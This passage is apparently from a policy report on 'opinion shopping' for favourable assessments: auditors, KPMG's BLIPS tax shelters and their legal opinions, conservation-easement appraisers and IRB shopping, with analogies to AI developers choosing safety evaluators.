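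The result thus depends on the findings that companies with a going-concern opinion changed auditors more often and that, after a change, last year's opinion predicted this year's less well. Opinion shopping would produce both. But a company might also leave its auditor after such an opinion because the two had fallen out or because it could no longer afford the fees, and a new auditor might have looked at the company afresh.

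### Opinions on internal controls

Sarbanes-Oxley also gave companies a new kind of opinion to shop for. Auditors now had to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will let a serious misstatement through, it must publish an adverse opinion. If it calls the problem only a "significant deficiency", it tells the company's managers and directors but not the public. The boundary between the two is vague, so auditors can honestly disagree about how to classify a problem.

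Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,846 company-years and found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their controls. The shopping was concentrated in cities where audit firms competed more closely for clients. Like the evidence from Chilean vehicle inspections, this suggests that competition can make assessors more lenient. When the researchers excluded companies that moved to smaller audit firms, they found shopping with only one of the two versions of their measure, which suggests that much of the leniency came from smaller firms.

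Companies that dismissed their auditors in the second half of the year showed stronger signs of shopping than those that did so earlier. The American Accounting Association's *As audit competition increases, so does corporate opinion-shopping* reports that 54% of the late switchers went to mid-tier or smaller firms, compared with 33% of the early ones, though there were only 85 late dismissals.

Newton and colleagues suggest that companies care more about these opinions than about going-concern warnings because investors find them harder to predict. Investors can already see financial trouble in published losses and missed debt payments, but they can rarely see bad internal procedures. The safeguards inside an AI company are similarly hard for outsiders to see, so a favourable assessment of them could be especially valuable to the developer.

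There is some evidence that shopping does harm. Companies also showed signs of shopping in the sample's 1,124 company-years in which the accounts were wrong but nobody had disclosed a material weakness. A more recent study, which the American Accounting Association summarises in *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*, found that companies shop more for opinions on their controls when investors are optimistic. This matches credit-rating theory, which predicts that assessments become less reliable in booms.

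### Shopping that leaves the opinion clean

A company with a clean opinion may still want a new auditor so that it can use accounting its current one would reject. Accounts depend on many estimates. A company that decides a machine will last ten years instead of five, for example, can spread the cost over more years and report a higher profit now. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) collected changes in such estimates from company filings and found that companies raised their reported income in this way more often, and by larger amounts, after changing auditors.

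Later events suggest that many of these changes were not reasonable, though some may have been. DeFond and colleagues write in their summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) that companies that used estimates to raise income after switching auditors were more likely to have to correct their earnings downwards, and their shares did worse in the following years. These companies also tended to have switched in the fourth quarter or after a disagreement with the old auditor. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* likewise concludes that companies with favourable opinions may replace their auditors so they can manipulate their earnings.

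Studies of going-concern opinions could miss this kind of shopping. The companies in DeFond and colleagues' study received fewer going-concern opinions because they reported higher earnings. A model that uses reported profit to measure financial health would overstate such a company's health, so a clean opinion would look unsurprising.

### A new partner from the same firm

Carl Bass, one of a small group of technical experts at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, questioned some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off the account under pressure from Enron's managers. The case is more direct evidence of motive than a statistical model can give, but such cases rarely become public, and researchers usually can't see who within an audit firm judged a client's accounts.

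In China, audit partners have to sign their reports. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* used this to study 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies could improve their opinions by getting their audit firm to change the partner in charge. Important clients succeeded more often, and companies succeeded less often when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The successful companies also reported lower-quality earnings.

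The researchers then compared the partners' records and found that where a change of partner had improved a company's audit opinion, the new partner was more inclined to give clean opinions than the old one. The Chinese evidence is therefore stronger than a prediction of what might have happened, because it shows that companies ended up with measurably more lenient partners.

The finding may not apply everywhere. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found that they shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners. The researchers who studied China had expected shopping there partly because audit firms competed fiercely, faced few lawsuits and had weak internal checks on their partners' work. A client would gain less from changing partners at a firm with stronger checks.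 Similarly, an AI developer would probably gain more from asking an evaluation group for a different lead reviewer if each reviewer set their own standard.

### When the shopper has a point

A company may change auditors because it believes the current one is too pessimistic. Choi and colleagues call this "switching for a different view" and contrast it with "switching for impaired independence", where the company wants an auditor that will give in to pressure. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart. The online retailer Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton in 2009 and soon replaced Grant Thornton with KPMG. Investors suspected opinion shopping, but the changes alone could not prove it.

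The two motives should have different consequences. An auditor that compromises its judgement would probably want extra payment, and its leniency might affect other parts of the accounts, whereas one that honestly disagrees with its predecessor needs no extra payment, and the company's accounts need not get worse. Choi and colleagues tested this on about 30,000 company-years, including 2,524 auditor changes. The companies that seemed to have switched to avoid a going-concern opinion later had to correct their accounts more often, used accounting judgements more aggressively, and paid their new auditors higher fees.

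This suggests that impaired independence is the more common motive, although the fees are weaker evidence than the corrections. An honest auditor might also charge a troubled company more, because such a company takes more work to audit and is more likely to involve its auditor in a lawsuit.

Some shoppers seem to have better motives. In *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, Chen, Francis and Hou (2019) studied American companies that moved from one office of their audit firm to another between 2000 and 2017. These companies did manage to avoid going-concern opinions, but those that succeeded were mostly at low risk of bankruptcy and tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms. They also had higher-quality earnings afterwards than the companies that did not succeed. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the companies were looking for a better-informed auditor.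 The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that appointed an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial centre, because its manager expected more expertise there.

It is a little surprising that office switches look so benign, because companies don't have to disclose them, which should attract those with something to hide. Hou, one of the researchers, notes that a company can switch offices "under the radar", whereas it must announce a change of audit firm and may see its share price fall. Office switches may look benign because the same firm remains responsible for the opinion, so it has little reason to let one office approve what another would reject. Hou still thinks regulators should require companies to disclose these switches.

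## How did tax-shelter sellers obtain favourable legal opinions, and what stopped them?

Researchers can study opinion shopping by the sellers of American tax shelters through the sellers' own e-mails, whereas in auditing they have to infer it from patterns in the opinions. In 2002 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to collect documents from accounting firms, banks and law firms, and it eventually gathered more than 235 boxes. Its staff report, *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), reproduces the arguments inside KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, about whether the firm's own products were legal.

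The shelters were sets of transactions with no real purpose except to cut the buyer's tax bill. KPMG designed them as standard products and sold four of them to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001. It gave buyers an opinion letter supporting the product, and for three of the four it also arranged a second letter from a law firm.

### Why a wrong opinion was worth buying

In a tax opinion letter, an adviser assesses whether a tax position is lawful and how likely it is to survive in court. KPMG usually issued a "more-likely-than-not" opinion, which put the chance of success above 50%. That was limited assurance for someone claiming a $20 million loss, but the letter was also meant to protect the taxpayer from penalties. A taxpayer who loses in court owes the unpaid tax with interest, and may also owe a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% for grossly overstating what an asset cost. The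 law excused taxpayers from the penalty if they had relied in good faith on expert advice. Accounting Today's *The LTCH court decision* explains that the opinion was supposed to prevent penalties that could make the whole effort not worth the risk.

Suppose a taxpayer would owe $4 million in tax on a $20 million gain, at a rate of 20%, and could buy a shelter for $1.4 million. The table compares buying the shelter with paying the tax, leaving out interest and legal costs.

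| | No opinion letter | Letter that blocks a 40% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Result if nobody successfully challenges the shelter | $2.6 million better off | $2.6 million better off |
| Result if the shelter fails | $3.0 million worse off | $1.4 million worse off |
| Chance of failure at which the buyer breaks even | 46% | 65% |

If the chance of failure is 55%, the letter turns the shelter from an expected loss into an expected gain. This is true even if the letter's reasoning is wrong and the buyer suspects it is, as long as a court later accepts that the buyer relied on it in good faith. The Treasury, which had no part in choosing the lawyer, bears the cost of the error. A certificate that gave an AI developer some legal protection could be worth buying for the same reason.

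KPMG told its staff to point out to potential buyers that the two letters would protect them from certain penalties if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later rejected the product.

### How BLIPS produced a $20 million loss

The best-documented of the four products is the Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, or BLIPS. The Senate subcommittee gives the example of a client with $20 million of income to shelter.

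1. The client sets up a shell company and puts in $1.4 million, which is 7% of the tax loss he wants.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million for seven years at 16%, about twice the market rate. In return for the high rate, the bank also pays the company $20 million at the start, called a "loan premium". The company now holds $71.4 million.
3. The company puts all of this into a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm that two former KPMG tax advisers had founded. The partnership takes over the debt, and a separate contract with the bank brings the interest back down to the market rate.
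4. The partnership changes most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back in 30 to 60 days, and makes some small currency bets. The bank requires it to keep $70.8 million in cash or liquid securities as collateral. Since the partnership has $71.6 million in all, only about $0.8 million is free.
5. After two to six months the client leaves, and the partnership repays the $50 million along with the premium.

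The client has paid some fees, but almost nothing else has happened. The tax loss comes from how he counts the debt. His company put $71.4 million into the partnership, which then took over what the company owed. If the whole $70 million counts as debt, his stake cost him $1.4 million and he can't lose more than that. If only the $50 million counts, and the duty to pay back the premium is ignored, his stake cost him $21.4 million. He gets little of it back, so he reports a loss of around $20 million and sets it against his other income. According to the opinion letters, he could claim the larger figure.

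For the shelter to work, the law required the deal to have some purpose besides saving tax, such as a reasonable chance of profit. A KPMG reviewer calculated in July 1999 that the currency trades would have to earn 240% a year to break even. Presidio's breakdown of the 7% fee for a typical deal included 0.7% of the tax loss to cover trading losses, or $140,000 on a $20 million tax loss, so the plan included a trading loss from the start. KPMG and the bank each took 1.25%, or $250,000. According to an e-mail about the law firm's fees, its share was 0.3%, which would be $60,000.

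KPMG sold BLIPS to 186 people in about a year and reported $53 million in revenue from it. The buyers claimed $4.4 billion in losses. According to documents that the subcommittee obtained, 169 of them reduced their federal taxes by a total of $1.4 billion.

### Who wrote the opinions, and on what facts

KPMG wrote a prototype letter and used it as the template for every client. Each further copy cost almost nothing to produce, both at KPMG and at the law firm Brown & Wood, which later merged into Sidley Austin. Brown & Wood charged at least $50,000 for each of its nearly identical letters, and some clients never spoke to a lawyer there.

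A legal opinion applies the law to a set of stated facts, so whoever controls the facts can largely shape the conclusion. KPMG wrote the facts, including statements about what its clients believed. In the BLIPS letter, the client declared that he had independently reviewed the economics of the investment and believed there was "a reasonable opportunity to earn a reasonable pre-tax profit". KPMG sent each client this statement to sign. Joseph Jacoboni, who had bought an earlier product, said in a lawsuit that he refused to sign for nearly two months because he didn't understand the transaction and couldn't vouch for the facts. KPMG would not change the wording, and he signed as his tax return deadline approached.

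Treasury regulations already barred opinions from resting on a statement that the taxpayer had reason to know was probably untrue. KPMG's staff knew this one was doubtful, because Presidio had told them in May 1999 that the chance of a profit was remote. By February 2000 the head of KPMG's technical tax office was worried about relying on the statement in new deals. All of the 1999 deals, at least 66, had closed and produced their tax loss by the end of that year, though the loans were supposed to run for seven years.

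Brown & Wood's opinion was meant to be an independent check, but in December 1997 Raymond Ruble, the partner responsible, wrote that his firm had agreed with KPMG to "jointly develop and market tax products and jointly share in the fees". For the BLIPS opinions, the two firms exchanged drafts and compared them side by side to make sure each covered everything in the other. A 1997 e-mail about FLIP, a predecessor of BLIPS, indicates that the law firm earned its fee whenever a salesperson told a client that a second opinion was available, whether or not the client bought one. The second opinion therefore gave buyers little additional assurance.

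KPMG had found a law firm that reliably agreed, so it did not need to canvass many others. Some customers may have gone from firm to firm themselves. In a February 2000 e-mail, an employee of Ernst & Young, another large accounting firm, described a client who had apparently failed to get an opinion letter through Ernst & Young. Ruble had reportedly told the client that Brown & Wood would issue the same opinion as before, and pointed him towards KPMG and another seller. The subcommittee's staff could not tell exactly what problem the e-mail was about, but thought it raised concerns about "opinion letter shopping".

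Other participants got favourable opinions by asking a narrow question. In a KPMG product called SC2, business owners temporarily donated shares to a charity. A Los Angeles pension fund that took part asked its own lawyers, who concluded that it was allowed to accept such a gift. The lawyers took their facts from a KPMG tax adviser, did not review the deal documents and gave no view on the donor's tax. Their opinion may have been correct, but the fund still had to rely on KPMG's assurance that the scheme was legal.

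### What the letters left out

Several KPMG experts thought that BLIPS would fail. At a meeting in February 1999 they identified two problems so serious that, according to Mark Watson, the reviewer in charge, most people left thinking the product would not go ahead. Two senior partners took two weeks to decide that it could. Watson accepted their view in April, but withdrew his support in May after hearing Presidio describe how the investments would work. The chance of profit was remote, and the bank could veto how the partnership invested the loan, which made him doubt that it was a real loan.

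The head of KPMG's tax business wrote that he was "amazed" and complained that this was the opposite of "speed to market". The head of the technical office wanted to go ahead, and asked whether the fees would be large enough to cover the risk of being sued. Watson had objected because the facts were unfavourable, so the experts agreed to add statements to the letter in which the parties would certify better facts. If the parties signed them, the opinion could stand. Watson wrote that he would "prefer not to be associated with" BLIPS but could reluctantly accept a more-likely-than-not opinion.

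Another reviewer, Steven Rosenthal, never agreed, and in March 2000 he was still writing that KPMG could not reasonably issue such an opinion. Lawrence DeLap, the head of professional practice, had to give final approval. He told investigators that he did so only after Watson expressed clear support by telephone. Watson did not remember the call. A training presentation for KPMG's salespeople rated the risk of BLIPS at about 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

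The client saw a letter that gave the firm's conclusion but did not mention this dispute, so it disclosed the views of KPMG's own staff selectively.

The staff report came from the subcommittee's Democratic minority, and KPMG denied at the time that it promoted tax shelters. Two years later, KPMG admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that its opinion letters for BLIPS and three other shelters were false and fraudulent in numerous respects, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). BLIPS is therefore an extreme case, but the same techniques would work with a law firm that sincerely believed in a borderline tax position.

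### Making sellers disclose their products

Before BLIPS existed, the law already required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS, but KPMG never registered one. In a 1998 e-mail, one of its senior tax advisers advised against registering OPIS, the product that came between FLIP and BLIPS, even if the law required it. He reasoned that an average deal would bring in $360,000 and expose the firm to a penalty of at most $31,000, and that competitors were not registering their products either.

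The IRS had more success when it published its own list of suspect transactions, which taxpayers and advisers then had to report. It listed BLIPS in September 2000, and KPMG stopped selling the shelter. Disclosure also helped the IRS find the sellers. In December 2001 it offered to waive penalties for taxpayers who disclosed their shelters and named the promoter, and 80 of the disclosures named Brown & Wood's successor firm. By August 2005 the IRS had collected more than $3.7 billion through a settlement programme for "Son of Boss" shelters, which include BLIPS.

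But the IRS can list a product only after finding it. By the time it listed FLIP and OPIS in August 2001, KPMG had sold them to 191 people and had already replaced both. KPMG also held back documents until the legal time limit for collecting taxes ran out. Of the $456 million it later paid, $228 million compensated the government for the taxes it could no longer collect as a result.

Congress raised the penalties in the American Jobs Creation Act of October 2004. An adviser that fails to report a listed transaction now owes $200,000 or half of its income from the transaction, whichever is greater, and the share rises to 75% if the failure was deliberate. In the 1998 e-mail, the penalty came to less than 9% of the fee, so the increase should give advisers a stronger reason to report products already on the list. If the law requires an adviser to report a new product that the IRS has not listed,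 the penalty for failing to do so is a flat $50,000. That would hardly have mattered to KPMG, which earned about $28 million from OPIS.

### Prosecuting the firms

KPMG avoided trial through an agreement in August 2005, in which the government postponed prosecution and promised to drop the charge at the end of 2006 if KPMG met its conditions. Besides the $228 million for lost taxes, KPMG paid $128 million to give up its fees from the shelters and $100 million for failing to register them. It also had to close the practice that advised wealthy individuals, stop all involvement with ready-made tax products, limit fees that were not based on hours worked, and accept an outside monitor for three years.

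In October 2005 the Department of Justice announced charges against 19 people. A judge later dismissed the charges against most of them, including Watson, because prosecutors had pressured KPMG to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. Four defendants went to trial, and in December 2008 the jury convicted three of them, including Ruble (*Fifth Circuit Decides Klamath on Economic Substance for Tax Shelters*, 2009).

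The law firms also paid penalties. Sidley Austin, which had inherited Brown & Wood's liabilities, paid $39.4 million in May 2007. According to the IRS (2007), the firm had issued opinions on potentially abusive shelters to more than 700 clients.

In March 2007, Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas firm that once had more than 600 lawyers, admitted developing tax shelters and issuing fraudulent opinions on them (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist*, 2007). By then about two-thirds of its lawyers had left, and it was closing its last office. The firm blamed a few lawyers in Chicago and its own failure to supervise them. It also agreed that it was subject to a $76 million penalty, and the IRS (2007) estimated that 1,400 of its investors would owe interest and penalties. Damage to its reputation did hurt the firm,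 but only after the government had exposed it, and until then its good name had made its opinion letters easier to sell.

It is hard to say how much the prosecutions themselves achieved. Accounting Today cites a government estimate that 207 of the Fortune 500 companies bought shelters from accounting firms between 1998 and 2003. But at Senate hearings in November 2003, nearly two years before the KPMG agreement, three of the four largest accounting firms said they had already stopped marketing shelters (Rankin, *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*). By then they faced IRS investigations, lawsuits from customers and public hearings. Those pressures probably ended the mass marketing of shelters by the largest firms, and the settlements made it costly to start again.

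### Taking away the penalty protection

Another approach is to stop legal opinions from protecting the buyer against penalties. A court did this in August 2004 in a case involving the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The fund had sold shares for about $1 million and claimed that they had cost about $100 million, according to Quimbee's *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States*. One law firm, which had advised on the leases behind the deal, gave an opinion that the partner who contributed the shares had a high cost in them for tax purposes. A second firm gave an opinion that this high cost carried over to the fund. The court disallowed the loss and imposed penalties despite the opinions. It found several important flaws in the second firm's advice and decided that the fund had not acted in good faith. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor* (2004) concluded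 that "unreasonable legal opinions will not protect investors from monetary penalties".

BLIPS buyers did better. In 2007 Judge Ward, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the BLIPS loans must be disregarded for tax purposes but that the taxpayers owed no penalties. An appeals court agreed on both points in May 2009, as the Journal of Accountancy (2009) reports. The investors lost more than $50 million in deductions, but the courts found that they had reasonably relied on professional advice, so the opinion protected them from penalties even though its conclusion was wrong. The two main investors were lawyers, and the Fifth Circuit (2014) noted that they had later used another shelter from the same family.

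The difference between the two cases shows the problem with leaving judges to decide, years later, whether a particular client acted in good faith. A buyer with respectable advisers can always hope to be found sincere. The 2004 Act set firmer rules for transactions that taxpayers must report. Taxpayers can no longer avoid penalties on these transactions by relying on an adviser who helped to organise or sell the shelter, who is paid by someone who did, or whose fee depends on the tax saved. Nor can they rely on an opinion based on unreasonable assumptions. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal suggests that Congress drew these conditions from the shelter litigation. The letters from KPMG and Brown & Wood would have been disqualified under them.

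This is a fairly precise remedy for conflicted assessors, but it does less to stop clients from shopping for a favourable opinion. A client may still approach several lawyers who have no connection to the seller and keep the one who gives the opinion the client wants. The bar also does not cover transactions outside the reporting rules.

In 2010, Congress further limited the protection that opinion letters gave taxpayers. A taxpayer now owes a penalty of 20% if a transaction lacks economic substance, or 40% if he also did not disclose it. A transaction lacks economic substance if it does not meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax or has no substantial purpose besides tax. Good faith is no defence, so an opinion letter cannot protect him from the penalty. *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection*, a law review article on the Long-Term Capital case, had predicted that such protection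 would effectively disappear in many cases if trends continued.

For a product like BLIPS, the 2010 rule puts the buyer back in the first column of the table, however the buyer found the lawyer. But someone who sincerely relied on careful advice pays the same penalty as someone who bought a template opinion. Perhaps for that reason, the IRS used the penalty cautiously, and until 2022 an examiner needed a senior executive's approval to impose it.

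### Writing rules for the letters

The Treasury also tried to improve the opinions themselves. In December 2004, it added rules for formal opinions on transactions with a tax-avoidance purpose to Circular 230, its rulebook for professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS. Under these rules, which it amended in 2005, advisers had to establish the relevant facts, avoid unreasonable assumptions and reach a conclusion on each significant issue. If they wrote an opinion to help sell a product, they had to disclose that in the opinion and tell readers to seek independent advice.

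Advisers could escape most of these requirements by stating prominently that the reader could not use the advice to avoid penalties. Advisers found it hard to tell which messages the rules covered, so they began to attach this disclaimer to almost everything, including routine e-mails. In June 2014 the Treasury replaced the detailed rules with a general duty to make reasonable assumptions and reasonable efforts to find the facts.

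The detailed rules might have discouraged some bad opinions, but there is little evidence that they improved advice, and a warning on every message soon becomes uninformative. The rules also repeated a standard that KPMG had already broken. The regulations in force in 1999 prohibited unreasonable factual assumptions, and KPMG's staff discussed in writing whether theirs were reasonable.

### When the shopping moved to appraisers

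A landowner who permanently gives up the right to develop land can deduct the fall in its value as a charitable gift. This arrangement is called a conservation easement, and many easements protect real habitats and farms. In the syndicated version, a promoter sets up a partnership that owns land, then sells investors shares in the partnership. An appraiser values the land as if it were about to become a resort or a quarry. If the partnership paid $2 million for the land and the appraiser says it could have been worth $10 million, the investors share a deduction several times larger than their investment.

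The promoter chooses the appraiser, and an appraisal is at least as easy to stretch as a legal opinion, because it depends on guesses about what someone might have built on the land. The rules that Congress and the Treasury wrote after BLIPS dealt mainly with legal advice. A lawyer could give an unobjectionable opinion on how easements work while relying on somebody else for the land's value, much as Brown & Wood had relied on KPMG for its facts.

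In December 2016 the IRS listed the easement deals whose promotional material offered investors a deduction of at least two and a half times their investment, but promoters kept selling them. Listing had seemed to stop BLIPS, but KPMG had a large audit business to protect, whereas many easement promoters had little else to sell. In 2022 the Tax Court also ruled the listing invalid because the IRS had not first asked for public comments, and the IRS did not finish a replacement until October 2024.

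In December 2022, Congress passed a blunter rule that disallowed the whole deduction if it came to more than two and a half times what the partners had invested. It exempted some deals, such as those involving family partnerships or land held for at least three years. A generous appraisal that puts a deal over the limit may now lose investors the whole deduction. Promoters can't easily dispute the amount invested, so this rule is much harder to get around by shopping for an appraiser than a standard of "reasonable" value. It will also sometimes deny a deduction to someone whose land really did rise in value.

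Enforcement has been slow. In 2025 the Tax Court disallowed a $78.5 million loss from a BLIPS shelter bought in 1999, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Finds Taxpayer Cannot Claim a $78.5 Million Tax Shelter Loss*.

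## Which safeguards have worked while the client still chooses?

American regulators have mostly let companies keep choosing their own auditors, but have tried to make opinion shopping harder or less rewarding. Companies have to announce a change of auditor, independent directors have a say in it, and the law limits what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Since 2004 a public body has also inspected the auditors. Researchers have found opinion shopping while most of these rules were in force, so the rules have at best reduced it.

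### Announcing a change of auditor

An American public company that changes auditors has to report it within four business days on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for important company news, as Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains. A rule called Item 304 sets out what the company must say. The version for small companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2008), covers:

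- whether the auditor left or the company dismissed it
- whether either of the auditor's last two reports was unfavourable
- whether the board or its audit committee approved the change
- any recent disagreement serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report, even if the two sides later settled it
- any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it.

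The company must show this account to the outgoing auditor, ask it for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees, and file that letter publicly. The letter is useful because a company usually prefers to describe the parting as friendly. According to Rietberg, the SEC complained in 1978 about companies that had reported no disagreements while their former auditors' letters described some.

Item 304 also covers cases where a new auditor accepts what the old one would have rejected. If the difference is material, the company must describe how the old auditor's method would have changed the accounts, which comes close to publishing both opinions. The manufacturer that switched auditors to keep its subsidiary's research costs out of its own accounts would have had to tell investors what the combined accounts would have looked like.

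The SEC added several of these requirements in 1988 with opinion shopping in mind. It had been worried by cases such as Broadview Financial Corporation, which it accused of overstating its income by about $4 million. Broadview had gone to four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its original auditor, before it found a firm that agreed with its accounting. In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on making companies disclose such consultations. Its broadest proposal covered every request for another accountant's opinion, even if the company kept its auditor. The comments were overwhelmingly negative, and that proposal was the least popular.

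The final rule covers only consultations with the firm that the company later hires. The SEC also dropped a draft requirement to report any other accountants whose views differed materially from the new auditor's. A company in Broadview's position could therefore comply without mentioning the firms that had turned it down. The rule mainly targets companies that dismiss a strict auditor. It does less to deter a company from consulting several firms, and nothing to deter one from keeping a lenient auditor.

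The SEC also needed a way to find out when a company had filed nothing. Its chief accountant asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, to make departing auditors tell the SEC about missing notices (Coulson, 1988, *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*). The AICPA (1988) replied that auditors might be sued for defamation if they reported a former client and by shareholders if they kept quiet. It preferred a membership rule requiring auditors to report every departure, so that nobody had to decide which ones were suspicious. According to Lennox, members later had to do this, and the SEC could compare their notices with the companies' filings.

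Lennox cites a 1982 study in which share prices fell when companies disclosed that they had changed auditors after a disagreement. Managers who own shares therefore have a reason to avoid such a change, but also a reason to deny that there was a disagreement. Rietberg reports that many companies and audit firms refused to count a difference of opinion as a disagreement. An auditor that has just lost a client may also want to avoid causing ill feeling. Of the 828 American companies in Lennox's sample that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, only 163 gave a reason, most often a wish for lower fees.

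Lennox found opinion shopping in both Britain and the United States, even though the American rules were stricter. Those rules may still have prevented some of it, since nobody knows how much American companies would have shopped without them.

Item 304 also relies on every public company having one main auditor at a time, so that the company can be required to report when it replaces that auditor. An AI developer that hires different testers for each new model may never formally dismiss anyone.

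### Making the second firm call the first

Accountants have a separate rule for requests from companies they do not audit. The profession adopted it in 1986, and the current version is the PCAOB's *AS 6105*. An accountant who receives such a request should ask the company for permission to speak to its current auditor. The auditor may know that managers dispute its view, or that the company has treated similar transactions differently. The second accountant can still disagree with the auditor after hearing its view.

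The standard also prohibits accountants from writing reports on hypothetical transactions. Otherwise, a company could describe its plans without giving its name, and the second accountant could not know that an auditor had already objected.

In the invented example with 1,000 AI systems, 240 of the 310 that failed their first assessment (77%) were unsafe, compared with 30% of all systems. A second assessor that knew a system had already failed would probably examine it much more closely than one that did not.

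Some accountants defended second opinions by pointing out that patients are encouraged to get them. Rietberg replies that a patient wants to know the truth about an illness, while an opinion shopper already knows what answer it wants. The patient also suffers if the second doctor is wrong, whereas a wrong second opinion in accounting hurts the investors and lenders who rely on the accounts.

The rule applies to oral advice only when the accountant concludes that the client will treat the advice as an important factor in a decision. It also exempts general articles and speeches, so a company can often work out a firm's view without asking. Nobody seems to have directly tested how much shopping the rule prevents, and Lennox's evidence of shopping comes from a period when the rule was in force.

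### Shopping among ethics boards

Medical researchers can also choose their assessor. Before testing a drug or device on people in the United States, they generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether the risks are reasonable and participants will understand them. Many boards belong to universities, but some are independent businesses that review studies for a fee.

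In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported "a few situations" in which researchers or their corporate sponsors disliked a review by one institutional review board (IRB) and went to another without telling it about the first. The inspector general called this "IRB shopping" and recommended that the second board should always hear about earlier reviews. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the idea in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), which noted that the only concern was that the second board would not know the first one's objections, and that nobody had said it was wrong to seek a second review.

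The FDA saw several difficulties with requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews. If they had to disclose only rejections, the rule would imply that rejections were more reliable than approvals. If they had to disclose approvals as well, boards might have to start writing down their reasons for approving studies. A board might also defer to a famous university's board that had made a mistake. And since researchers would tell only the new board about earlier reviews, the FDA might never learn that someone had broken the rule.

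The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006, after receiving 55 comments. Its withdrawal notice, *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), says that most commenters reported little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not think it was a significant problem. Many also feared extra work and delays. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was not common enough to justify a rule.

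This was weak evidence that shopping was rare. A sponsor that had shopped had little reason to tell the FDA, and a board could not report a rejection it didn't know about. The FDA wanted information before adopting the disclosure rule that the rule itself would have produced.

Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, showed how much boards could differ. Kutz (2009) told a congressional committee in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had made up a device to help women heal after surgery, forged a researcher's medical licence and sent the same kind of vague proposal to three independent boards. One board unanimously approved it after minor edits, without checking a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". An employee of the second board called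 the proposal "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The GAO chose boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start, so they may not have been typical. The test also didn't measure how often real sponsors go from board to board. But a sponsor that had started with either of the strict boards could then have got approval from the lenient one.

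The investigators also set up a fake board, with only a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The six companies may have wanted only speed, but none could have known much about the board's standards.

Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake device, received a warning letter from the FDA and decided to close. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that the board had to transfer about 300 active trials to other boards. The undercover test thus removed a lenient assessor from the market, which a rule requiring disclosure of earlier rejections might not have done.

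### Audit committees that objected

An audit committee is a group of company directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor. Its independent members have no other ties to the company, so they should be less likely than managers to want a lenient auditor. Lennox tested whether such committees object to opinion shopping.

Lennox estimates that shopping motivated 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17.1%. Switching auditors cut those companies' estimated chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points, but raised the other companies' chance by almost two points. These opposite effects help explain why earlier studies, which grouped all auditor changes together, found no improvement.

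Companies had to disclose whether the committee had approved the change. At the 684 companies that had one, the committee approved 37 of the 98 shopping dismissals (38%) and 379 of the 586 other dismissals (65%).

A missing approval could mean only that the committee took no part in the decision. Lennox checked this using the number of committee meetings. Committees met more often than usual in a year when the company dismissed its auditor, apparently to discuss the change. They met about as often when the company seemed to be opinion shopping as when it did not, which suggests that they took part and objected. The evidence is indirect because outsiders could not see the minutes or votes.

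On average, 24% of audit committee members left during the year of the dismissal. Members were more likely to leave when Lennox inferred from the model that the committee had disapproved of shopping. The effect was clear for independent members, but not statistically significant for members with ties to the company. Directors outside the committee were no more likely to leave when the company was shopping. Either the independent members resigned because they did not want to be associated with the change, or managers removed them. Either way, the committee was weaker the next time the company chose an auditor.

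The study cannot show how many dismissals the committees prevented. Companies disclosed the committee's view only when they dismissed their auditor, so the data include only objections that failed. Shopping accounted for 14% of dismissals at companies with a committee and 30% at those without one, but the difference was no longer significant once Lennox allowed for company size.

In the 1990s, audit committees could object but did not have the final say. Sarbanes-Oxley later put them in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. Opinion shopping then fell temporarily, but it is hard to tell how much the committees contributed, because public inspection began at about the same time.

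### What auditors may earn from a client

SEC rules forbid auditors to accept contingent fees from companies they audit. A contingent fee depends on the result, such as a fee paid only if the auditor gives a clean opinion. The same reasoning supports paying rating agencies upfront, and Congress adopted a similar rule for tax-shelter opinions in 2004.

Even a fixed fee depends partly on the verdict if the client can hire another auditor next year. The more an auditor earns from a client, the more it has to lose by being strict. This is the main argument for stopping auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

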